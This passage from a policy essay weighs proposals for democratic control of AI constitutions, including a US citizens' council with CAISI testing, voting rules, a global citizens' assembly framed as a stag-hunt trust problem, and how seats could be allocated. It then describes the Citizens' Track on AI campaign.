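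| Who has the final say | The voters, under the government's threshold | Each company, which picks one of the three or gives up federal contracts |

Frazier's sketch of the council leaves out the voting rule, which could matter a great deal. Suppose 55 members prefer cautious constitutions, 45 prefer permissive ones, and there are at least three constitutions of each kind. If every member votes for three constitutions and the three with the most votes win, the cautious ones take all three places with 55 votes each. Under the single transferable vote, a constitution needs 26 of the 100 votes to be sure of a place, so the 55 members can fill two places and the 45 can fill one.

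The second result seems fairer to the council's minority. But each company then chooses among the winners, so every company that disliked caution could adopt the permissive constitution and ignore the other two. A proportional rule for the council would thus give the companies more freedom. A company whose own submission was among the three might not have to change anything.

The plan gives citizens real authority over the final list and lets them revise it every two years. Its weak point is how the agenda is set. A group of parents or disabled users needs 100,000 signatures to submit a constitution, while a company needs none. CAISI could also influence the result when it decides which components are "key", much as moderation did in Anthropic's experiment. Frazier stresses that CAISI would not select constitutions, but it could still shape the outcome by keeping one off the ballot.

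This matters more if the government wants a particular result. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that President Trump threatened AI companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development. Under such a president, CAISI might find undue risks in a constitution that told models to help with a slowdown. Publishing the criteria before anyone submits a constitution would help, as would letting the council overrule CAISI by a vote. Frazier could also reply that the companies' present control is no better protected. Austin observes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are setting up their own safety authority, modeled on a body that polices American stockbrokers, but without the federal regulator that oversees that body or any other outside oversight.

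Citizens' lack of expertise is a less serious problem here than it looks, because the council would choose among finished documents after three months of preparation, and CAISI would test how models trained on each document behaved. Testing would be essential because a model does not always follow its constitution. Neerav Kingsland, who works at Anthropic's internal think tank, said at an event the Harvard Gazette covered that he would not claim Claude follows its constitution all the time.

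Rose would divide the work differently, with the public setting values and priorities and experts implementing them. This division is sensible as long as implementation doesn't change the values. In Anthropic's experiment it did, because how the researchers balanced helpfulness and harmlessness partly determined what the public's principles meant in practice. A council could keep more control if experts had to bring such choices back to it, with examples of how the model would behave under each option.

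### Deciding for the world

Frazier's council would contain only Americans. The American public can fairly set conditions on what its own government buys, but Frazier also expects large companies and other organisations to prefer models that meet the same standard, and he counts this as a strength of the plan. The more widely the standard is adopted, the more the council decides how an assistant treats people who could never have been selected for it, such as a nurse in Lagos. Amodei's combination of democratic governments would cover more people and make it harder for one government to abuse the technology. It would still exclude everyone who lives under a dictatorship, although they have done nothing to lose their say.

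A global citizens' assembly could include them. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, call for an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. The essay is about the speed of AI development, but such an assembly could also decide whose values count in AI or which rule to use for aggregating them.

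Landemore and Tang answer the objection that such an assembly would have no power to enforce anything. They compare the race between AI companies, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but cooperates only if they trust the others to do the same. Suppose a company values a shared slowdown at 4, racing while its rival slows down at 3, racing together at 2, and slowing down alone at 0. If it thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so it should slow down if p is greater than two thirds. A trusted outside witness could raise p above that level without forcing anyone.

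Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators could serve as the witness on their own if the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds. Their argument for separating the witness from the companies is convincing, but whether a witness helps depends on how the companies value the outcomes. If racing while the rival slows down were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and trust would not help. The same difficulty would arise if the assembly chose rules for combining values. A company that expected to lose little by following them might only need to know that its competitors would too, while one that expected to lose most of its customers would need a law to make it comply.

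Independence from governments protects the assembly from capture, but only governments could give it legal force, and someone still has to pay for it. There is also no world register from which to draw the members. In 2021 the organisers of a global assembly on climate change drew 100 locations at random, giving densely populated places a higher chance, and asked local organisations to recruit people nearby. This was a reasonable solution, though the local organisations could influence who came forward.

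The seats could also be allocated by country rather than by population. In an assembly of 1,000 that matched the world's population, Americans would hold about 40 seats and Icelanders would usually hold none. If every member state of the United Nations had five seats, Iceland would have as many as India. People who think of humanity as individuals would more readily accept allocation by population, while people who think of it as a set of nations might prefer equal seats for each country. The organisers would have to choose how to allocate the seats before the assembly could meet.

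The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to bring community assemblies and global citizen deliberation into international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and groups from India and Uganda. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next UN dialogue on AI governance, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies. Many small assemblies could hear from people who would never sit in a single global one.

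The assemblies would also spread the work of organising, but not all of the discretion. Whoever writes the toolkit will influence the questions in every assembly that uses it, and the people at the workshops came because they were already interested. Connected by Data, a campaign group, is the secretariat for now. If assemblies in 50 countries report different conclusions, the secretariat or the UN will have to summarise them, and will face the same editorial decisions that Anthropic's organisers faced when they merged similar statements. Governments would then decide whether to act on the summary. The campaign could limit the summarisers' discretion by letting each assembly check how the summary represents it and publish any dissent.
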